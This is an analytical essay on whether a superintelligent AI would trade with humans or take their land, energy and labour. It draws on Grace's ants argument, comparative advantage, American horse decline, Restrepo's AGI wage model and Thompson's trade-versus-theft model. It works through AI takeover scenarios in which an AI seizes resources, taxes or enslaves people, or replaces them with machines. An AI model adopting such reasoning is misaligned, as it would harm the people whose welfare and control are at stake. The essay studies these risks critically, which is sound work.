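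The figures for AI research mix the two kinds of help. A researcher may interrupt an agent because it has made a mistake that would ruin the experiment, or because the researcher has decided that a different experiment would be more interesting. Only the first kind of help would matter to an AI that wanted the experiment for its own purposes. King's point about important questions has the same ambiguity. A question about heart disease is important to people because they die of it. An AI that didn't care about people might agree that the question was good by human standards and still have no reason to study it.

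Experiments isolate skill better when everyone pursues the same goal. In Li and colleagues' experiment, every participant was trying to predict the same patterns, and the human crowd added something that the models lacked. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret because it matters why the authors in it rejected the agents' studies. If they did so because the conclusions didn't follow from the data, any AI that wanted true conclusions should listen to them. If they found the studies dull, their judgment would matter only to an AI that wanted to interest human readers.

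## Ants: whether trade fails for lack of value or lack of communication

An AI that had no use for human scientists might still pay people to do other things for it. Sceptics usually reply that "we don't trade with ants", meaning that humans are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer us, and that if they did, we could just take it.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that it is mostly wrong to say we don't trade with ants because they have nothing to offer. She thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would gladly pay for, and that we don't hire them because we can't make an agreement with them. An AI could talk to us, so she concludes that comparing humans to ants fails in the most important respect.

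### Cleaning a cafeteria for five dollars a day

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase away other insects, look for leaks behind walls, carry glue to a crack or spy on people. Humans could get almost none of this by force, because attacking a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace also estimates the price of ant labor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To estimate how much they could do, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that removes a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour, so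 $5 would buy less than nine minutes of a cleaner's time.

These numbers are rough, but correcting them would probably strengthen her argument. By her own figures, 70 grams would feed only 35,000 ants. The meat ants' colony was therefore either much smaller than a million or collecting other food as well, so a million ants could presumably carry more than she assumes.

The difficulty in trading with ants is that nobody can tell them what to do or promise them sugar for doing it. An ant may not even remember a commitment it made five minutes ago. Grace points out that a very simple deal would benefit both sides. If the ants all left the house, people could put a plate of honey in the garden and stop poisoning them.

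On this account, ants meet condition (1), because people want things done that ants could do, and often condition (2), because people have no easier way to get them done. Grace admits that humans may be in a worse position, because an AI might eventually do everything we can, while ants can do things we can't. But she adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while. She also wonders whether an AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it could probably work out how to talk to them.

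If so, the ants would be hired mainly for their tiny bodies rather than their minds. An AI that pays a person to carry something or get out of the way would likewise make little use of the person's mind. Even if Grace is right, her argument gives an AI little reason to value human intelligence.

### Is communication what is missing?

Some critics think ants lack the understanding to work for people, as well as the language. To clean a floor, a worker has to tell a crumb from an earring and notice when the job is done, and a colony might be unable to do this even with perfectly clear instructions. This is a fair objection to Grace's explanation of why people don't hire ants. It weakens her conclusion about humans less, because many of the jobs on her list would need no more understanding than a trained dog has, and people have far more than that.

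A bigger problem for her argument is that communication doesn't always lead to trade. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *We don't trade with ants*, Lorenzo Buonanno gives slavery as a counterexample. Enslaved people could talk to their owners, make promises and do skilled work, but the owners forced them to work because they had the power to. Condition (4), that the stronger party gives something in return for what it wants, can therefore fail even when the two sides understand each other.

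Max H points out in *Max H's Shortform* that current AI systems are in a position like the ants'. People pay OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, but they cannot pay the model itself to work harder, at least not in a way it understands and enforces. It is also unclear what ChatGPT would want in return. Language is not the obstacle, since people can discuss almost anything with it. To trade, a party also needs to want something and be able to hold out for it.

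Communication can also make a weak party worse off. People already communicate crudely with ants through bait, which signals that poison is food. A superintelligence that could explain a fair deal to humans could also persuade them to accept an unfair one.

### Dogs, bees and gut bacteria

The kind of trade that would protect people is an exchange that either side can refuse, so each has to offer enough to get the other to agree. People rarely trade this way with animals, even animals that understand humans well.

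A sheepdog learns commands and works for food and praise, but it can't take its skills to another farm. For thousands of years, breeders have also favored dogs that did what people wanted. The first wolves to live near humans may have benefited from more food and better protection, but their descendants could not renegotiate the arrangement. An AI that wanted help from humans might similarly find producing more obedient humans easier than bargaining with the existing ones. Many dogs do live well, but largely because their owners are fond of them.

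Beekeeping depends less on obedience, because bees make honey and pollinate plants without instruction. Beekeepers give them shelter, but also breed them selectively, subdue them with smoke, replace their honey with cheap syrup and kill queens that perform badly. A forum commenter called Robin considers this an exploitative form of trade, and notes that a colony's only alternatives are to attack or to swarm away. The chance that the bees will leave gives a beekeeper some reason to keep the hive tolerable. People would have less of this protection if an AI controlled everywhere they could go.

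Another commenter, Teddy, suggested gut bacteria as a more hopeful comparison. We feed them, they help us digest our food, and their chemical signals may affect how hungry we feel. Nobody negotiated this arrangement, which lasts because feeding the bacteria takes almost no extra effort and replacing them would be hard. The example is therefore better evidence for the value of being hard to replace than for trade. Being hard to replace gives them only limited protection, since people with a dangerous infection take antibiotics that kill many of their useful bacteria.

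Rob Bensinger replied that flesh-and-blood humans would be the best possible equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only as equipment would eventually phase them out. He also doubted that an AI powerful enough to take control would still gain from keeping humans. Teddy objected that AI couldn't yet do anything without people, and that nobody had explained to him how it would end this dependence. His objection is a good reason to expect AI to need people for some time, but it doesn't show that condition (5) would hold once machines could run the power stations and chip factories.

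Most insects have no such relationship with us. People neither use them nor negotiate with them, and they survive where nobody wants the land. An AI might neglect humans in the same way, which would do them little harm until the AI found a use for the land where they lived.

At least one animal seems to bargain with people. Robin mentions the monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and exchange them for snacks. They can do this with no shared language and very little ability to communicate, presumably because they hold something the tourist can't safely take back. A tourist who tries to grab a phone may lose it or get bitten.

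### Honey, mosquitoes and the price of leaving

Grace's deal, in which the ants get honey for leaving, doesn't require them to be good at anything. But someone who only wants the ants gone won't spend more on honey than it would cost to get rid of them, and ant poison is cheap. The honey would also feed the colony, which could then send more ants.

People may refuse to pay others to leave even when paying is cheaper than killing them. Suppose some migrants enter a country without permission and offer to leave for $1,000, pointing out that killing them would cost the government $20,000. The government would probably treat this as extortion, partly because paying would encourage others to try it. Humans have a better claim than these migrants because they were on Earth before any AI, so they are more like ants that have lived for years on an empty plot where someone now wants to build a house.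 The builder might pay the ants to move, but only up to the cost of exterminating them, which may be less than the nest is worth to the ants. Ants that leave a kitchen can go into the garden, but people would have nowhere to go if an AI wanted the whole surface of the Earth.

Matthew Barnett, who wants faster AI development, suggests that a deal with mosquitoes might be cheaper than exterminating them. People could offer them a steady supply of stored blood, much of it from cattle or pigs, if they never bit anyone again. Wiping them out would be extremely difficult and would harm the environment. He thinks even people who cared nothing for mosquitoes would prefer the deal, and that they don't make it only because mosquitoes can't agree to anything. Technology might make extermination cheaper, but the price of stored blood might fall as well.

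Barnett was arguing against the general claim that a much stronger party will always destroy a weaker one when it can, and his mosquito example does count against that claim. He deliberately left human trade with AI for another discussion. That case is different in an important way, because getting rid of humans would free the land and energy they use, while getting rid of mosquitoes would bring little except an end to the bites.

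Extermination is also a single expense, but the blood would have to be paid for every year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, paying forever costs as much as paying 20 years' worth at once, and at 1 per cent, 100 years' worth. An AI that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would use a very low rate, so it could prefer an extermination that people, who care less about the distant future, would consider far too expensive.

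### People who break the agreement

Even if an AI wanted to trade, some people would not cooperate. If it offered a town's residents money to move, a few would be insulted and try to sabotage it, even with no hope of winning. One critic of Grace's essay guessed that between 0.1 and 20 per cent of a population would react this way. The same critic would not trade with talking ants if even 1 per cent of them were likely to attempt sabotage.

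No data support the guess, but even a small risk can make a deal not worth making. Suppose an honest worker is worth $100 to the AI after wages, and one worker in a hundred is a saboteur. The AI would then lose money on average by hiring at random if each saboteur did more than $9,900 of damage. Human employers face the same problem, so they vet applicants and keep new staff away from anything vital, and an AI could do that too.

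Hostile people would still exist if an AI refused to trade, and driving people out without paying them would probably create more saboteurs. The risk of sabotage is therefore a weak argument for theft, but it does give an AI a reason to be selective about its trading partners. If it dealt only with the most compliant 1 per cent of humanity, it would have about 80 million partners and no commercial reason to spare anyone else.

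People would also have to trust the AI, but they might have no way to tell whether it intended to keep its promises, and no way to punish it if it broke them. Similarly, an ant that understood the offer of honey might still be unable to tell whether the honey was bait.

### When a toddler offers to cook dinner

An AI might be able to talk to people and still find that working with them was more trouble than it was worth. Suppose a toddler offers to cook dinner for free. The toddler can talk and is eager to help, but you would still say no, because you would have to explain every step, watch the stove and clean up afterwards, and you might have to throw away $77 worth of ingredients.

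Comparative advantage is a reason to delegate to the toddler, freeing your time for more valuable uses, only if supervising takes less time than doing the job yourself. If you need an hour to cook dinner and an hour and a half to supervise the toddler cooking it, you lose half an hour even though the labour is free. The more valuable your time is, the greater that loss. Similarly, a more capable AI would gain by delegating work to humans only if instructing them and checking the results took less effort than doing the work itself.

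Slowness is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. If an AI thought 1,000 times faster than a person, it could do about six weeks' worth of human thinking while it waited an hour for an answer. But it could spend that time on other work, as people do after posting a letter, and leave a small program that needs little computing power to deal with humans. Delay would mainly rule people out of jobs where the next step depended on their answer.

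The effort needed to check human work varies more from job to job. A computer can usually check a formal proof with much less effort than it takes to find one, and anyone can see whether a field has been cleared. Advice about a complicated plan is harder to judge. If the AI had to redo most of the analysis to check a human adviser's advice, it would save little by asking. If it skipped the check, the harm from one bad suggestion could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones.

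The AI might also have ideas that humans couldn't follow. Grace answers that two parties need few shared concepts to trade, and for simple deals she is surely right. People could buy wood from intelligent ants and pay in sugar. Employing the ants in an office would be harder, because they would have to contribute to meetings and guess what their colleagues vaguely wanted. Communication is therefore likely to be easiest for jobs such as carrying, clearing and moving away, which make little use of human intelligence. A superintelligence may be unable to explain to us the problems on which it would most want a second opinion.

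### Ant-sized robots

Several jobs on Grace's list are open to ants only because nobody can yet build a good enough robot of that size. Once engineers can, the owner of a blocked pipe will compare the price of the sugar used to pay the ants with the price of running the robots. People could also breed ants that ate less and accepted a smaller share of the gains. Talking ants could object, but they would have nothing to offer that the owner couldn't get more cheaply.

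The same could happen to people who were excellent communicators and completely reliable. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use human bodies as a source of power. Suppose the machines instead paid people to pedal generators, and everyone pedaled all day as promised. Condition (2) would still fail, because the cyclists would lose most of the energy in their food as heat, and the machines could get more electricity by burning the food in a power station.

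## Horses, sunlight and human wages: what comparative advantage promises

Pedalling is a poor way to make electricity, but people may have other things to sell. Comparative advantage is probably the best reason to think humans could keep trading with a superintelligence, though it guarantees less than people often assume.

### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't save us. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both, needing 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, or 50 in all.

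Now suppose Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns, which takes 16 hours, and 15 hot dogs, which takes 9, so it works for 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and works for 45 hours. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia has saved an hour and Sylvania has saved five.

The trade works because the two countries give up different amounts to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both better off, and Yudkowsky's price is 2. The principle doesn't determine where in that range the price will settle. At 1.6 buns for each of the 15 hot dogs, Freedonia would save 2.6 hours and Sylvania only one.

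This argument doesn't depend on the size of the capability gap. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog, and the original trade would still save Sylvania five hours. But it would save Freedonia only 3.6 seconds, which is less time than it would take to check 15 hot dogs. The trouble of dealing with a weaker partner, as with the toddler who offers to cook dinner, could easily outweigh the gain.

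### Doctors and scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist and blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known case that comparative advantage could protect human jobs. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary and still pays the secretary to type, because he makes more money spending his own time on deals.

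An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time in the same way. But every copy needs compute, and human brains don't use any. Smith imagines that the same compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith adds that people in a very rich society might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

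Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for Smith's argument to matter. Smith answered that more AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for AI, so the value of the other things AI could be doing would never fall to zero.

Smith is right that the human wage wouldn't fall to zero, but people need a wage well above zero. As long as compute earns more than it costs to produce, companies have a reason to produce more. They will use it for the most valuable jobs first, then for less valuable ones. Suppose they eventually have so much that the compute for an appointment costs $10. A patient can then buy $1,000 worth of care for $10, so a human appointment that provides $200 worth will hardly sell for more than $2. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, another blogger's reply to Smith, objects more generally that his model depends on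 simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was made for.

Smith grants an important exception. Humans don't need compute, but both they and AI need energy. If energy were the only constraint on producing more compute, companies might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. As precedents, he cites the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and sometimes leave nearby households short, and a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened.

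He doubted this would happen with AI, because governments would probably step in and energy isn't the main obstacle to making chips. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. But when he reposted the essay two years later, he said readers could take it as an argument for limiting data centres, so that AI never used too much of the land and energy that people need.

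This is sensible policy while governments are in charge. Smith also assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits, and he lists as a separate worry that AI might come to own its own means of production. A superintelligence acting for itself might not obey a limit on data centres, so his exception for energy matters more in that case than for the job market in the near future.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

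In his essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for our sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, had at the time is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do so just because he can, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise won't spare our sunlight just because it would lose so little.

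You could try to sell him something instead. Yudkowsky suggests an Oreo cookie, but points out that Arnault can buy one for much less in a shop. So condition (2) could again prevent the sale, even if he wanted one badly enough to pay $77.

The low price doesn't help people, even though eight billion of them might seem able to produce $77 worth of almost anything. The AI would compare what people made from the sunlight with what its own machines could make from it. If the machines made more of what the AI wanted, it would gain by taking that sunlight, whether the Earth received one part in two billion of the Sun's output or half of it.

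An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with very little energy. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food takes far more. Yudkowsky mentions this figure to show that the size of the solar system doesn't matter. The extra room wouldn't make an indifferent AI generous, and an AI that cared about people could provide for them without using the whole solar system.

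The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies would see a system with modest wants as a failure and build a more ambitious one, because ambition is more profitable. That is plausible while companies still decide which systems get built. The outcome is less certain if the first system to gain control is satisfied with a few power stations and prevents anyone from building a rival.

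### Who can refuse a trade?

The hot dog example leaves out what the Sylvanians eat while they work and whether Freedonia could use their land. Yudkowsky calls it an oversimplification, because the arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist. He adds that it isn't always profitable to give horses enough hay to live on, and that to Europeans, the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

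The story also assumes that Sylvania can refuse to trade. If Freedonia offers bad terms, the Sylvanians can go back to working 50 hours on their own. They never lose from trade because they only accept trades that beat this alternative. If Freedonia conquered Sylvania, it might still have the Sylvanians make hot dogs, since that would still be the efficient use of their time, but it could keep nearly all the hot dogs.

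Yudkowsky observes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that horses won't go to glue factories once cars arrive. This is true, but the reason is that horses never traded with anyone, so the theorem didn't apply to them. They couldn't turn down an owner's terms or go and live on land of their own. His conclusion still holds, but the question becomes whether people would be able to trade, like the Sylvanians, or would be in the horses' position. People have property and legal rights that horses lack, and these would help for as long as somebody could enforce them against the AI.

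Even a worker whose rights are secure may earn too little to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. The Sylvanians are safe because they could feed themselves before they traded, which someone with no land or savings can't do.

### What happened to American horses

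According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Equine 2015* (2017), American farms had 19.8 million horses and ponies in 1910 and 1.6 million in 1974, a fall of 92 per cent. The number rose to about 4 million in 2007, then fell to 3.6 million in 2012. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gives a farm count of 2.4 million for 2022.

Changes in counting may exaggerate the recovery. Since 1993, any place with five or more horses, donkeys or mules has qualified as a farm, except businesses such as race tracks. The next census found almost a million more horses than the previous one. Many horses live off farms, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) puts the national total at 6.65 million.

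Tractors replaced horses because they did more work at a lower cost. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in which using tractors instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. Horses and mules lasted longest in the South, on plots of cotton and tobacco too small to justify buying a tractor. But by 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days a year. The animals still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that didn't guarantee the work would cover the cost of feeding them all year.

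The claim that unwanted horses went to the glue factory is only slightly exaggerated. In 1940, slaughterhouses supplying the animal food industry took 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956 they took about 49 per cent, mostly to make dog and cat food. The earlier decline must have had other causes, presumably including farmers breeding fewer replacements.

Yudkowsky blames the cost of hay, but Smith notes that food became cheaper over this period. Smith thinks the land for urban stables and the human effort of looking after horses became too valuable to use on them. On both accounts, horses lost out because they needed something that people could use more profitably elsewhere.

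The partial recovery had little to do with farm work. Horses are still around largely because people are fond of them. In 2015, USDA found that 47 per cent of the places it surveyed kept their animals mainly for pleasure and 25 per cent mainly for farm or ranch work.

Unlike horses, people can learn a new job when a machine takes over their old one. For two centuries this has helped wages rise along with automation. It would stop helping if machines could do the new jobs too.

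### What a person's work is worth when machines can do it all

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models such an economy mathematically in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. He includes physical work, because he assumes computers can control the machinery, and therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. A job may need so much compute that automating it isn't worthwhile. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

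Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests this might include energy production, science and logistics. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. His possible examples are hospitality, literature and academic economics. In his model, AI systems eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

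Even if humans had a comparative advantage in wine, AI would eventually make wine as well as bread, because compute keeps growing while the human workforce stays the same size. As bread became more plentiful, people would offer more of it for the same few bottles of wine, until it was worth using compute to make wine too. This may seem to contradict comparative advantage, but Ricardo, the economist who developed the theory, never ruled this out. When one country is much bigger than the other, it makes both goods, and its own costs set the price.

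This isn't entirely bad for the smaller country. A huge Freedonia would need far more hot dogs than Sylvania could supply, so it would make most of its own. In a competitive market, each hot dog would then sell for the 2.25 buns that Freedonia gives up to make one, which is the best price Sylvania could get.

Human workers in Restrepo's model are in a similar position. They earn what it would cost to do their work with compute. Suppose that reproducing an hour of a plumber's work takes 50 units of compute, each able to produce $2 worth of goods elsewhere. The plumber can earn $100 an hour, because hiring her frees the 50 units for other uses. If a better program later needs only 5 units for the same work, and a unit is still worth $2, her wage falls to $10.

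If all work is a bottleneck, total output eventually approaches

Y = A × (Q + C)

Here Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers together earn A × C, so their share of total income is C / (Q + C). If Q and C are both 1, workers receive half. If Q rises to 99, they receive 1 per cent, and if it rises to 9,999, they receive 0.01 per cent. Their total earnings are the same in all three cases, but the economy is 5,000 times larger in the third case than in the first, and almost all of its income goes to the owners of compute.

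This limit also applies to supplementary jobs. If they paid more than the compute needed to replace the workers costs, companies would automate them. People keep these jobs because so many can do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as Restrepo's forecast for most human work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

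Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so the limit is still a long way off. He cites an estimate that total computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion human brains would then supply a negligible share.

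Wages could take different paths towards that limit. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and people are waiting for better programs, each new program can make wages jump. Workers with skills that programs still lack may earn a large premium, which disappears once a program can do the last of their tasks. Smith describes a similar result in an earlier model by Korinek and Suh, where wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task. High wages before then would therefore be weak evidence about condition (5).

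### Why average wages might still rise

Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. His proof uses an imaginary zone without AI. If workers earned $30,000 on average before AGI and $20,000 after it, a representative 1 per cent of them could move to the zone and work exactly as people used to. They would again produce $30,000 each, while the rest of the economy would lose only the $20,000 each had been adding. The move would therefore raise total output. But competitive markets in the model already maximise output, so the average wage can't have fallen to $20,000.

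This is the Sylvanians' protection again. Workers can't do worse than they would on their own, because working on their own is still possible.

The proof assumes that the economy before AGI has no computers, and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. It also assumes that markets are competitive, that workers earn exactly what they add to output, and that doubling every input doubles output, which makes a small zone as productive per person as the old economy. The result concerns wages as a whole, so some workers can lose while others gain.

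The assumption about scarce resources is the hardest to accept, because people in the zone would need land and energy. A farmer might grow $30,000 worth of food a year on a field that rents for $5,000, until the owner of a data centre offers $100,000 a year for it. She would have to leave if she were a tenant, but if she owned the field, she could stop farming and live comfortably on the rent.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, but thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the total of wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. This is a good answer for people who own land in a human economy with working courts. But if a superintelligence could take a farmer's land without paying, the farmer would lose both the crop and the rent.

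In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". The paper's proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could therefore gain from the whole move to full automation and still lose from the part that remains. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also think the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value their work adds.

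They question whether doubling every input would double output, since rare minerals might still run short and people want different things as they get richer. They also doubt that any amount of compute could replace human athletes, because sport gets its value from human struggle. In slides for a talk on his paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo replies that even an art form everybody considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages only for a select few. Such jobs also depend on customers who care about watching humans, and an AI might have no interest in human sport.

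Thompson and colleagues give workers some hope that this would happen slowly. Ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4 per cent a year in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would stay worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

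### A living wage in watts

Wages that stay above zero may still be too low to cover the subsistence cost, the price of the land, food and energy that keep a person alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose energy is the only scarce resource, and a buyer wants a job done that takes a person eight hours. The figures for machines in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows how much power a superintelligence's machines would use.

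If a machine needs 1,000 watts for eight hours to do the job, it uses 8 kilowatt-hours. The buyer would pay a person up to that much, which covers the body's 2.4 and leaves 5.6. If engineers then cut the machine's power to 50 watts, the same job takes 0.4 kilowatt-hours. The buyer will now pay at most 0.4, a sixth of what the body uses. The person can still find work at that wage, but will starve on it, because hiring them must cost no more than running the machine. The wage falls below subsistence once the machine needs less than 300 watts.

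This comparison is too favourable to the human, because people can't eat electricity. Suppose crops turn 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them into food, and solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity. Growing 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food then takes 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight, enough for panels to produce 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The person could earn a living only if the machine needed more than 6,000 watts, so even the less efficient machine would outcompete them. An AI might lower this threshold by finding a better way to make food than farming, but people's need for clothes and housing would raise it.

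The scarcity of compute that Smith points to would raise what people could earn. If hiring the chips cost as much as another 10 kilowatt-hours, the 50-watt machine would cost the buyer the equivalent of 10.4 kilowatt-hours in all, and a person could earn enough to cover the body's 2.4 with 8 to spare. A shortage of chips could therefore keep wages above subsistence even if machines became far more energy-efficient than people. But an AI that wanted more compute would try to end that shortage.

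## An AI strong enough to steal: Thompson's model of trade and theft

A superintelligence might be able to take whatever it wanted, in which case wages would not matter. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the strongest economic case that it would still stop short of taking everything. The AI in his November 2025 paper gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson works through four situations, giving people less power each time, and asks whether the AI would do best to buy the zinc, steal all of it or steal only some.

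### If people can punish theft

At first, a human government is strong enough to punish the AI, perhaps by fining it, limiting its electricity and compute, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal the zinc without being punished, would next prefer to buy it, and would least like to steal it and be punished. It will therefore buy the zinc if it expects people to punish theft.

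People will punish an AI for stealing only if it is worth the trouble. Suppose a theft costs them $10 million. They will recover the zinc and punish the AI if that costs $2 million, but not if it costs $50 million, and an AI that foresees the higher cost will steal. Punishing an AI presumably gets harder as the capability gap between it and people grows, so the threat of punishment is likely to protect people less.

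### If people can move to a rival

In the next case, no government can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals, and each AI can steal only in its own territory. If the local AI takes everything, people will move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less, leaving the local AI less to steal later. It may do better to skim, taking little enough that people stay.

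Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Competition limits how much the AIs take, but none of them pays for zinc, because skimming always gets an AI more than buying would. Competition helps people only if a rival AI will treat them better and they can take their work to it. A programmer can move more easily than a zinc mine, but moving would achieve nothing if the AIs agreed to take the same share.

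### If one AI rules everyone

People have nowhere to go if one AI controls everything. For this case, Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument about dictators. A ruler who expects to stay in power gains from what his subjects will produce in future, so he leaves them enough to give them a reason to keep working.

Let S be what the AI gets from seizing all the zinc today. If it does that, people have little reason to make more, so it gets only a small amount, s, in each later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets T in every period. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the AI values 100 units of zinc next period as much as 90 units now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI will tax if

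δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gains today by seizing instead of taxing. The left side accounts for people producing less afterwards. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, δ has to be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 145. When δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 105.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a long life is not enough to make an AI patient. In this example, an AI that could invest stolen zinc and earn more than about 36 per cent per period would do better to seize everything, however long it expected to live. People rarely find investments that good, but an AI whose factories were building more factories might.

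The AI never trades in this situation, because it gets more by taxing than by buying. Thompson acknowledges that this is a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return, and he counts enslavement as a version of it. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them in the long run, so he concludes that its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". It would not protect them from cruelty that raised output, such as hens suffer on factory farms. This part of the model gives people a reason to expect to stay alive, and perhaps healthy, but no reason to expect freedom.

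Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by capping the share of output it takes, because people who trusted the cap would produce more. Some human rulers have done this. But nobody could force an all-powerful AI to keep its word, so the cap would last only while the AI cared enough about future output.

### If the AI has only one chance to take

In Thompson's last situation, the AI doesn't expect to be around to collect taxes. There might be many AIs, for example, each with only a weak hold on the humans in its area. If people produce a lot of zinc, the AI will take it all, so they produce only what they need for themselves. That amount isn't worth the energy and compute it would take to steal. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry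 in west central Africa in the late precolonial period.

Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it buys, after paying for it, and I the value of ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. The zinc arrives only after a wait, so the purchase is worth βE today, where β measures patience over that wait. The AI will pay in advance if

β ≥ I/E

If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI will ignore people, who will go on producing just enough to live on.

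In Thompson's model, people get the full benefit of trade when the AI pays in advance, which is their best possible result, and they only lose under a ruling AI. These payoffs contradict his statement that people are worse off in each situation than in the one before.

This result depends on some generous assumptions. An AI that could steal zinc could presumably also take back its payment once the zinc arrived, but the model doesn't give it that option. People would be safer asking for something they could use immediately, such as a cure for a disease. Thompson also assumes that people would keep their side of the deal, because the AI would otherwise take what little they had. But in his model, they benefit equally from the payment whether or not they do the work. If the work were unpleasant enough, some people would take the payment without doing it and risk losing what they had.

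### An AI that can replace people

Thompson assumes that what humans produce stays worth having in all four situations. A footnote defends this by appealing to comparative advantage, since the AI would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. But comparative advantage doesn't ensure that people produce enough to justify the land and energy they use.

The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, gives the ruling AI another choice. It can pay a single cost, K, for machines that take over the mines and yield R in every period after running costs. Replacing people is then worth R/(1 − δ) − K, which is better than taxing them if

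R − T > K(1 − δ)

Suppose R is 40 and K is 200, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Patience (δ) | Seize everything | Tax people | Replace people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 60 | −120 | Seize |
| 0.9 | 145 | 300 | 200 | Tax |
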